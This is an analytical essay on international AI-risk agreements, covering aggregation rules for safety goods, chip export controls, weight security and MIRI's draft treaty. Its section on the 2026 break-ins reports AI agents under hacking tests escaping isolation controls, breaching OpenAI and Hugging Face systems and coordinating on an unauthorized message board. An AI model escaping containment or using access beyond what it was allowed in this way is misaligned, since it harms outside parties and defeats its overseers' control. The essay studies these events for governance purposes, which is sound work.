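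*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no government would race if it understood the danger. It says a state would defect only if it believed it had something like a 95 per cent chance of gaining great power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. In the two-state game, such a state would race, and it would still race if it raised its estimate of the chance of killing everyone from 5 to 15 per cent. The argument therefore depends heavily on how far governments can be persuaded of the danger.

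According to the same page, an alliance of worried powers could deter a government that doubts the risk by threatening to act against its project, by force if necessary. In the two-state game, a state that puts the risk at 5 per cent expects a payoff of 8.5 from racing alone and 4 from holding back, so an expected penalty of more than 4.5 for racing would make it hold back. The alliance would have to find the project in time, and the doubting government would have to believe that others would risk a war to stop it.

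## Which aggregation rule fits each part of AI risk reduction

An alliance that threatens force against one government's AI project must believe that a single reckless project could cause a disaster, whatever everyone else does. That would make preventing an AI catastrophe a weakest-link good. People who have tried to classify AI risk reduction disagree about whether it is one.

AI Impacts divided the problem between mutual restraint and a single best effort, but it classed technical safety as a single best effort only when considered in isolation. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt at technical safety if there were no race, but feared that a race would lead them to put speed ahead of safety.

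The weakest-link view rests on the possibility that a single superintelligence could determine the outcome for everyone. If nobody could control the first one, and it could stop any project capable of opposing it, the outcome might depend on the developer least concerned with safety. The same possibility also supports the opposite view. If the first superintelligence were safe, it could stop the dangerous projects, and one careful developer would have protected the world.

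When the first developer to finish determines the outcome, safety depends on how careful that developer is, so neither the minimum nor the maximum rule fits. Suppose three developers have safety levels of 9, 6 and 2. The world's safety level is 9 if the most careful one finishes first and 2 if the least careful one does. Because care takes time, a race pushes the result towards the minimum.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, classes work on safety standards as aggregate effort, and basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest link. Its best-shot category covers breakthroughs in areas such as formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification.

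Classifying each part of AI risk reduction separately makes sense, but the classification of standards is doubtful. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with less burdensome rules. If developers can move freely, the country with the laxest rules determines how safely they work. Applying a standard is then a weakest-link good, even if many countries share the work of writing it.

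### Not building a system nobody can control

If an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill or disempower people everywhere, one developer could cause the disaster and the others' restraint couldn't make up for it. Restraint would then be a weakest-link good among the developers able to build such a system.

Partial restraint could still buy time. Suppose five developers would need 2, 3, 4, 7 and 12 years to build one:

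| Developers that stop | Years until someone builds the system |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| The fastest | 3 |
| The fastest two | 4 |
| The fastest three | 7 |
| The fastest four | 12 |
| The slowest four | 2 |

The world gains ten years if the fastest four developers stop, but none if the slowest four do. The real delay could be longer, because followers would have less to learn from, or shorter, because cheaper chips would let new developers enter. The extra years help only if people use them, for example to work out how to control such systems or to persuade the remaining developers to stop. Permanently preventing an uncontrollable system therefore requires every capable developer to hold back, while delaying one requires only the leading developers to do so.

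The AI company Anthropic has changed its policy because of a similar argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

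Under a strict minimum rule, a lone pause would have no effect, good or bad. Anthropic says that it could make the world less safe, because careful developers that fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. This is closer to a best-shot argument, since it assumes that one careful developer at the frontier does a lot of good. A company that earns its money at the frontier also has an obvious interest in believing this argument. If each developer instead posed a small, separate risk, a lone pause would make the world slightly safer.

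The policy does make two conditional promises about highly capable models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors at that level can contain the risk, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs. The second promise is like a weakest-link player's promise to choose 7 once everyone else has. If every developer made only this second promise, none would have to go first.

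### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got around the controls that isolated them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and the model mainly responsible was one it used only internally.

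Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR, an independent research institute, found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also broke into real systems during testing.

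Hugging Face had no control over OpenAI's precautions, yet it suffered when they failed. One developer's failure can therefore harm outsiders before the developer has released anything, so rules that apply only to products on the market would come too late to prevent such harm. But the incidents at the three companies look more like a sum than a minimum, because each break-in was a separate harm and preventing any one of them would have helped.

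We also learn little from the break-ins about whether a failure could cause a catastrophe. The agents were trying to get past an evaluation. Hugging Face had counted 17,600 actions by late July, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, noted that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud system as a simulation. That is only partly reassuring, since an agent can also simulate a deletion to find out what it is able to delete. But the weakest-link rule applies only if one developer's failure is so harmful that other developers' care no longer matters, and these break-ins came nowhere near that.

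### Alignment research and its adoption

Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. As with a vaccine, one team can discover a method, but many others have to use it. Let qᵢ be the quality of the best method that developer i publishes, and let uᵢ be the share of the best published method that it applies. The least safe developer then reaches a safety level of

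max(q₁, q₂, …, qₙ) × min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Suppose the best method has a quality of 8, and three developers apply 100, 90 and 25 per cent of it. The safety level is 8 × 0.25 = 2. Improving the method to 10 would raise the level to 2.5, while getting the third developer to apply half of the existing method would raise it to 4.

Discovery is probably a better-shot good rather than a strict best-shot one, because a second method may catch failures the best one misses. Even if one successful team is enough, nobody knows in advance which it will be. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reproduces a 2024 statement by Chinese and Western AI scientists, who want independent funds for safety and verification research to grow to a third of AI research and development.

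Safety research can also make AI systems more capable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and can make it both safer and better at its tasks. A government may therefore fear that joint safety research will help a rival catch up.

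A method can make each advance safer and still increase the total risk. Suppose developers make one advance a year, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. A new method cuts that chance to 6 per cent per advance but lets developers make two advances a year. The yearly risk rises from 10 to 11.6 per cent.

Safety methods spread more easily when they also improve capability. Developers adopted training on human feedback without a treaty because it gave them better products. A method that slows a system down, or stops it from doing profitable work, needs a law or an agreement to spread. Rival governments may be least willing to share the safety research that developers adopt most readily, because it also improves capability.

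Some safety measures can spread without this problem. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues write that the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. They think research on verification and shared protocols may suit cooperation between rivals in AI.

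The two kinds of research are hard to distinguish clearly. Blomquist and colleagues list shutdown mechanisms and access controls among the measures that developers can separate from capability, and say that better methods of supervising very capable systems are harder to separate. But evaluation frameworks appear on both lists. They also give interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, first as an example of the overlap and later as an example of separable work.

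Discovering safety methods takes only a few strong contributors, but adopting them is a weakest-link good among developers of dangerous systems. If the leading developers keep their best safety methods secret because those methods also raise capability, the others can't adopt them even if they want to.

### Security of model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards, and nobody can reliably get the copy back. Barrett's weakest-link category includes securing nuclear materials, where a thief looks for the worst-guarded store. But AI models differ in capability, so the worst-guarded model isn't always the one that matters most:

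| Developer | Capability of its best model | Skill needed to steal it |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 |
| B | 9 | 2 |
| C | 7 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 |

A thief with a skill of 2 can steal from B, whose model has a capability of 9, or from D, whose model has a capability of 4. If D raises its security to 3, the thief can still steal B's model. If B raises its security to 3 instead, the thief can steal only D's. The weakest link is therefore the developer with the most capable model that the thief can reach. If D published its weights, everyone would have a model with a capability of 4, and guarding a less capable model would protect nobody.

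Model weights are expensive to produce, so developers have their own reasons to guard them and should free ride less on security than countries do on emissions. But a theft that loses a developer some sales could do much more harm to the rest of the world, so the developer will probably still spend too little on security. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors deploy systems that attackers can exploit.

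An agreement could reduce the amount of security that developers need. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry base the security required for its most demanding category of models on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime, so members of the regime would not have to treat each other as threats. In the example, if every thief with a skill above 1 joined and kept its word, B's existing security would be enough. However, governments spy even on their allies, and a promise not to steal weights would be hard to check.

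Weight security is therefore a weakest-link good among developers near the frontier. Even very poor security at a small developer with an outdated model matters little.

### Defence against misuse

People could use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. A company can block suspicious users and train its models to refuse dangerous requests, but a blocked user may try another company. Suppose that five AI services each have 20 would-be attackers among their users. The table shows how many attackers still get help, depending on how many of the blocked ones switch to a service that doesn't block them:

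| Services that block attackers | None switch | 70 per cent switch | All switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 60 | 88 | 100 |
| 4 | 20 | 76 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Blocking misuse is a summation good if nobody who is refused switches to another service, and a strict weakest-link good if everybody does. Opportunistic criminals may give up when a service refuses to help, but a determined group will keep looking. Anthropic recommends stronger protections once a model could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to design a new biological or chemical weapon. Even such a team should be unlikely to get around those protections reliably.

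Most damage from cyberattacks adds up, so stopping some attacks is worthwhile. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack exploited the flaw with a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. It disabled computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals, because their owners hadn't installed the fix. Writing the fix was a best-shot good, while installing it was closer to a summation good, since each organization that did so protected itself and slowed the attack's spread to others.

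An engineered pandemic needs only one release, so preventing it is much closer to a weakest-link good. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but a determined customer will look for a company that doesn't check. The main objection is that one laboratory might invent a vaccine that works against almost any virus, which could make a release much less dangerous. Nobody has such a vaccine yet, and countries would still have to produce and deliver it quickly, so prevention has to remain the priority for now.

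Cyber defence can improve a little with each company or country that takes part, while prevention in biology depends much more on leaving no gaps.

### Incident reporting and monitoring

Blomquist and colleagues compare monitoring to disease surveillance and class it as a weakest-link good, because an outbreak that one country misses can spread to others. The scientists' statement that Gardels reproduces takes a similar view, calling for an international body to ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a response).

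One incident report can warn everybody. Suppose five developers use the same flawed method, and each has a 30 per cent chance of discovering the flaw in a given year. If all five would report it, there is an 83 per cent chance that everyone is warned. If only three would, the chance is 66 per cent, and if only one would, it is 30 per cent. Each additional reporter helps, though by less than the one before, so reporting is closer to a summation good with diminishing returns.

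A developer that reports a failure risks embarrassment, lawsuits and new regulation, while its competitors can learn from the failure without taking those risks. Aviation has reduced this problem by protecting people who report. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, and they can usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. AI developers would need to withhold some details even from each other. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests for dangerous biological or chemical capabilities can involve sensitive security information.

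Developers also have to recognize a warning before they can report it. In its account of the July break-in, OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios.

Checking whether states comply with limits on AI is a different task, because one hidden project could defeat the limits. A gap in monitoring matters most in a country with enough chips and expertise to run such a project, but other countries may be able to fill the gap. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had publicly admitted the accident. Outsiders can similarly track some of the chips and electricity that AI training needs. Monitoring for compliance is therefore a weakest-link good only where outsiders can't detect enough on their own.

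### Could one careful leader protect everyone?

Some people see the whole problem as a best-shot good. They think a careful developer should build a safe superintelligence first and use it to protect everyone from less careful developers. For this to work, the developer has to win the race, its system has to be safe, its defences have to beat other people's attacks, and other governments have to accept its power. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be about 41 per cent.

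Winning is hard for a developer that takes time over safety. Several developers may also each believe they are the careful one. If three of them do, each has a reason to race to keep the other two from winning, so their shared belief in a careful leader speeds up the race. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead wouldn't solve this problem, because the promise lapses once the company no longer thinks it has a significant lead.

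*Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, from the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, rejects the second condition. It argues that nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, so it doesn't matter who is in charge. It compares an international project to alchemists agreeing on the best plan for turning lead into gold. This argument is about what people know now. If they could learn how to build one safely in a few years, a leader with a long enough lead might succeed, but a leader who was only a few months ahead would have to gamble.

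Even a leader that intended to wait might not keep waiting. The same source notes that NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on its fatal flight after three delays in quick succession, and that operators at Chernobyl had already tried three times to run the test that destroyed the reactor. It suggests that three delays may be the most people will tolerate. Two disasters are weak evidence for this, and NASA had postponed the previous shuttle flight at least five times before launching it safely. But the pressure to go ahead would be much stronger for a developer that thought a careless rival was close behind. Anthropic has reported break-ins by its own models despite publishing a detailed safety policy.

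Suppose the leader builds a safe system, and its defences stop 99 per cent of attempts to cause a catastrophe. If others make 100 independent attempts, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. The odds probably differ between fields. A superintelligence might repair software faster than attackers could find new flaws, but protecting billions of people from a new virus would also require factories, deliveries and public trust. If the leader doubted its defences, it could try to stop others from building dangerous systems, but that would probably require coercion.

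Other governments would have good reason to resist the best-shot plan. AI Impacts expected them to see any country developing superintelligence as a significant security threat, because its leaders could build the system to favour their own country or political allies. The leading country could promise to share the benefits, but others might be unable to enforce that promise once it had won. The plan therefore still depends on mutual restraint, since the winner would have to refrain from using its advantage for itself.

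AI Impacts hoped that a norm like the taboo on using nuclear weapons could help, perhaps supported by a treaty among the countries able to develop superintelligence. But nuclear-armed states also have to fear retaliation, and a country with a decisive lead in AI might not have to. A longer lead would give the careful developer more time to make its system safe and prepare its defences. It would also give other governments more reason to fear that developer and more time to act against it.

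## How many states an AI agreement needs under each rule

An agreement could need a single member or nearly every state with a well-funded university, depending on which part of AI risk it covers. The table gives the smallest membership that would have the intended effect, with rough numbers for late 2026.

| Rule | Purpose | Who has to take part | Roughly how many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Discover safety methods | One or a few funders | 1 to 3 |
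| Minimum | Prevent an uncontrollable system | Every state able to build one | 2 for a delay, about 12 for a lasting ban |
| Threshold | Keep outsiders short of the chips they need | States that control chipmaking, plus China | About 5 |
| Sum | Reduce ordinary misuse | As many as possible, largest first | 2 for most of the benefit |

The United States could pay for safety research by itself, and a second or third funder would mainly insure against failure. Under the sum rule, a member's size matters more than the number of members. Suppose two states host 80 per cent of the world's AI services and 30 others share the rest equally. An agreement between those two would secure 80 per cent of the possible benefit, and each further member would add two-thirds of a percentage point.

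The lists of states for the minimum and threshold rules are harder to draw up because they depend on what each state could do now and in a few years.

### Who could build frontier AI

The leading AI developers are in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and China (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot). Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

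*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Californian research group where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In the 2026 conference version, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They add that catching up wouldn't necessarily mean building something uncontrollable, because nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence.

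They don't say who the next developer would be. France has Mistral, Britain hosts much of Google DeepMind's staff, and the Gulf states have money for data centres. A rich state that can buy chips doesn't need long to build a data centre. According to Finke, the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre is about four months, and the fastest planned build of about a gigawatt will take twelve. The Kyoto Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force, so a list of today's capable states could be out of date before a treaty took effect.

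Skilled people are scarcer than buildings. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to frontier research. David Luan, who then ran an Amazon research lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 with the computing budget for a frontier model. A small group is easier to track, but if a few dozen of them moved abroad, the agreement could need another state.

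Open-weight models give other states a head start. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in late 2025 that the best of them trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A state that downloads one can use it and train it further, though it still needs chips and researchers to build the next model.

### Chips as a lever

A coalition can shorten the list of capable states by controlling something they all need. MIRI describes how few companies make advanced AI chips possible:

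| Step | Main suppliers | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia and other American companies | United States |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |

A state-of-the-art chip needs all four steps, so the suppliers of any one step can prevent production if they all refuse to sell. Refusal is a weakest-link good among suppliers of the same step, since an outsider needs only one willing seller of memory, for example. Across the steps it is a best-shot good, since complete refusal at one step is enough. In principle, the Netherlands alone could stop outsiders from building new advanced factories. But its refusal would not affect machines already installed in Taiwan or finished chips. Stopping sales of finished chips would require Taiwan, the United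 States and all potential resellers to refuse.

Export controls have already had one serious test. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China since 2019, and the United States began restricting sales of top AI chips there in 2022, though it later relaxed some of the rules. Chinese developers are still only about seven months behind. The controls may well have widened the gap, but an AI agreement would still need China.

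MIRI wants China in the coalition, and argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, no outside country could realistically make state-of-the-art AI chips. That seems right, because China is struggling to reproduce each step of chip production despite its huge electronics industry, and no other outsider comes close to its resources. Control of the chip supply can work against other outsiders, but it can't replace China's membership.

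### MIRI's draft agreement

Under the draft, members would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². They would also ban research that makes general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

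These limits are strict. Among open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 took roughly four times the permitted training compute and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B roughly five times. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the cluster limit to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Few states can build a frontier model, but a great many have such a laboratory, so the states that have to admit inspectors far outnumber the frontier powers.

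The draft is an agreement between the United States and China that other states would join later. The two would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus and could add members. The council could amend the agreement for every party without the consent of those not on the council.

None of the fifteen articles says how many states must ratify before the agreement takes effect. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives parties 120 days from entry into force to gather their chips in declared facilities, but it doesn't define entry into force either. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without such a rule takes effect once all the states that negotiated it have agreed to be bound. For a bilateral deal, those states are the United States and China. If fifty states negotiated the book's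 version, each would have a veto unless they agreed on a different rule.

That gap matters because either founder would take a large risk by starting alone. Two named states are enough to begin the pause, but the chip controls work only once Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea apply them too. A clause consistent with the plan's logic would therefore also require those controls to be in place first.

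### Can a coalition restrain outsiders?

Scher and colleagues write that a halt must extend to all countries, while MIRI argues that partial adoption need not make an agreement fail. The two claims are compatible, because a state can halt without signing. In MIRI's plan, states outside the coalition couldn't buy new chips, and their old ones would wear out. They also couldn't secretly rent the coalition's chips remotely, because inspectors would monitor those chips. Members would offer supervised computing power and technical help to states that joined, and restrict trade with those that didn't. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, then launch cyberattacks, and finally destroy its hardware.

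The first premise is that outsiders won't have enough chips. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips and outsiders together own 40,000. The coalition then has to keep leaks below 60,000 chips, which is why MIRI considers it vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. Outsiders' chips would wear out, but better methods could more than make up for the loss. If a fifth of an outsider's chips failed in a year, while better methods cut the computing power needed to a third, the remaining chips would provide 2.4 times as large a share of the requirement as the full stock did before.

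MIRI also assumes that the coalition would notice a secret project in time. Its draft relies on national intelligence agencies and whistleblowers as well as inspectors. But the whole Executive Council must approve a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. If the council has two members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to act on its own intelligence or drop the matter. In the book's version, the council has 15 members and a majority can order an inspection, so no single state can block one.

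The founders also have to stay in the agreement. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A small state might do so under pressure, but it's hard to see who would make the United States or China comply. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice and point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters.

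Finke recommends a notice period of only four months. He imagines an outsider that acquires enough chips and starts building a data centre, and thinks members should be free to respond before it is finished. A long notice period gives members time to disarm a state that is leaving, whereas a short one reassures a state that it won't be trapped in the agreement while an outsider overtakes it. With either period, one outsider with enough chips could make the coalition collapse.

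MIRI's last premise, that members could stop a determined outsider by force, is the weakest. MIRI hopes for at least as much adherence as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined that treaty, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues insist that a breakout to superintelligence can't be allowed to happen even once, so the treaty's record falls short of their own standard.

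MIRI cites the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for force. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and members of an AI coalition would be far more reluctant to bomb a data centre in Russia or India, which do. A lasting ban therefore needs to include the states that others couldn't safely coerce. Those are probably the nine with nuclear weapons, even though Pakistan and North Korea are far from the AI frontier today. Adding Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea for their role in chipmaking brings the list to twelve. That number is a judgement, and it would be higher if rich states without nuclear weapons proved harder to coerce than MIRI expects.

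MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that members would have to make building superintelligence impossible, because some powerful actors will be too drawn to it for the threat of force to deter them. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain and the Soviet Union. Those alliances show that enemies can make enormous sacrifices to cooperate when they both see the danger. But Britain didn't need inspectors to check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building the enemy's army, whereas members of an AI coalition would suspect each other of secretly building superintelligence.

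### How the list grows

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing power needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a cluster 1/27 the size could train an equally capable model after three years.

The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored has 16 H100s. Running at half its peak speed, it would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is too slow to be much of a threat. After three years of threefold annual gains, it could train an equally capable model in about 54 days. To keep the original safety margin, members would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about 0.6 of a chip, so inspectors would have to look for single chips.

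The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their 95 per cent range was 5 to 14 months, which means the requirement could fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. After three years, it could be anywhere from a sixth of the original to less than one-hundredth.

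The next table shows how much this uncertainty matters for membership. Suppose that a dangerous system needs 100,000 chips today, and that ten states own 1,000,000, 300,000, 30,000, 20,000, 10,000, 5,000, 3,000, 1,000, 500 and 100. None of them acquires any more. The table counts the states that could build the system:

| Yearly fall in chips needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
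|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3-fold | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 5.3-fold | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

So even a perfect ban on chip sales wouldn't keep the number of capable states at two. In the middle row, a treaty that included every capable state at the start would cover only a third of capable states three years later.

Steady progress gives some warning before more states join the list, but another invention like the transformer could add several at once. Scher and colleagues note that this design, which underlies today's language models, cut the computing power needed about sevenfold by itself, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress.

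Small clusters may improve more slowly than these figures suggest. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from methods whose advantage grows with scale, and that small models had gained far less than assumed. If they are right, a university-sized cluster would take longer to become dangerous, but states with mid-sized national computing centres would still join the list fairly soon.

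Members can revise the limits as methods improve. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found that proposed treaties start regulating training at thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. They also cite two researchers who recommend revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years to cover models with the same capability. Each reduction brings more laboratories and countries under the rules, including some that joined when the rules didn't affect them.

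If MIRI's proposed ban on research worked everywhere, the list of states an agreement needs would stop growing. But one published discovery can help every developer in the world, so preventing discoveries is a weakest-link good among all the states whose researchers might make them. Many more states have such researchers than have frontier data centres. MIRI expects that a rogue state with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage through research alone. This is plausible for a small isolated team, since testing new methods also takes computing power, but less plausible for a country like India, which has thousands of trained engineers and its own chips.

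### What governments have agreed so far

No existing arrangement combines the right members with limits on frontier AI:

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China understanding, November 2024 | 2 states | No | AI in nuclear command and control |
| US–China AI dialogue, September 2026 | 2 states | No | Talks and a channel for AI incidents |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 1 state and 6 companies | No | Internal controls and outside auditors |
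| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | Mostly Western states | Yes, once ratified | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law |

Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) suggested building on the 2024 understanding with an official dialogue on military uses of AI. The 2026 dialogue followed a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Axios reported that the United States calls the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the governments planned another exchange by November.

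It resembles an early step in MIRI's path to an agreement, in which the two countries set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits. A channel for incidents could lower the risk of a misunderstanding, but it doesn't require either side to slow down. Two states may be the smallest possible number for an international agreement, but each still has to reach agreement within its own government. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that at least nine American agencies have some role in frontier AI and none is clearly responsible for risk talks with China, while Beijing has no clearly empowered body for evaluating frontier risks.

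The White House accord covers leading American developers and the chip designer Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, President Trump described it as a way for the companies to police themselves. If each company's precautions reduce a separate risk, the accord could do some good without China. Under the minimum rule, it would do little even if every signatory complied.

The Council of Europe convention needed only five ratifications to take effect, three of them from the Council's own members. But *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* explains that it exempts national defence and most research on systems that aren't yet available for general use. With these exemptions, the convention could gain fifty members without restraining any frontier training runs.

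### Effect and legitimacy

A two-state deal might delay superintelligence, but other states could reasonably question those two states' right to decide. Under MIRI's draft, they could lose access to chips if they refused to join, and would have no vote on amendments if they did join. Scher and colleagues argue that the small council is faster and more flexible, and that it reflects where power lies.

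The book's version gives more weight to consent. Its 15-member council has the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, and every party has one vote in a yearly conference. In a treaty with 190 parties, any one of them could block an amendment to the main text, which makes that text hard to change. Routine changes to the technical limits need only a majority of the council, so the limits could still be adjusted as computing needs fall.

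Wide membership matters most if the coalition ever uses force. Members would promise not to treat one another's strikes as provocations, but that promise wouldn't bind states that hadn't signed. MIRI's draft appeals to the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a half-built data centre hardly qualifies as one. The Security Council could authorize force, but that takes nine of its 15 votes and no veto from the two founders, Russia, France or Britain. The last three are already on the list of twelve.

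MIRI's plan has an advantage over the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons that everyone else gave up. MIRI stresses that its agreement would stop the superpowers too. Smaller states would be accepting the same halt as the superpowers, provided they could check that the superpowers had stopped.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a model for combining the two numbers. It entered into force in 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. The treaty named the first three because it would not have been worth having without them, and the other forty showed that it was more than a pact among nuclear powers. It lasted even though France and China stayed out until 1992, because its main aim was to stop new states from getting the bomb. An AI treaty could require ratification by the United States and China, perhaps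 also by the Netherlands and South Korea, and by forty other states.

An AI agreement could hardly name Taiwan as a member, even though Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, because China would refuse to sign a treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Any count of members would then omit one of the most important participants.
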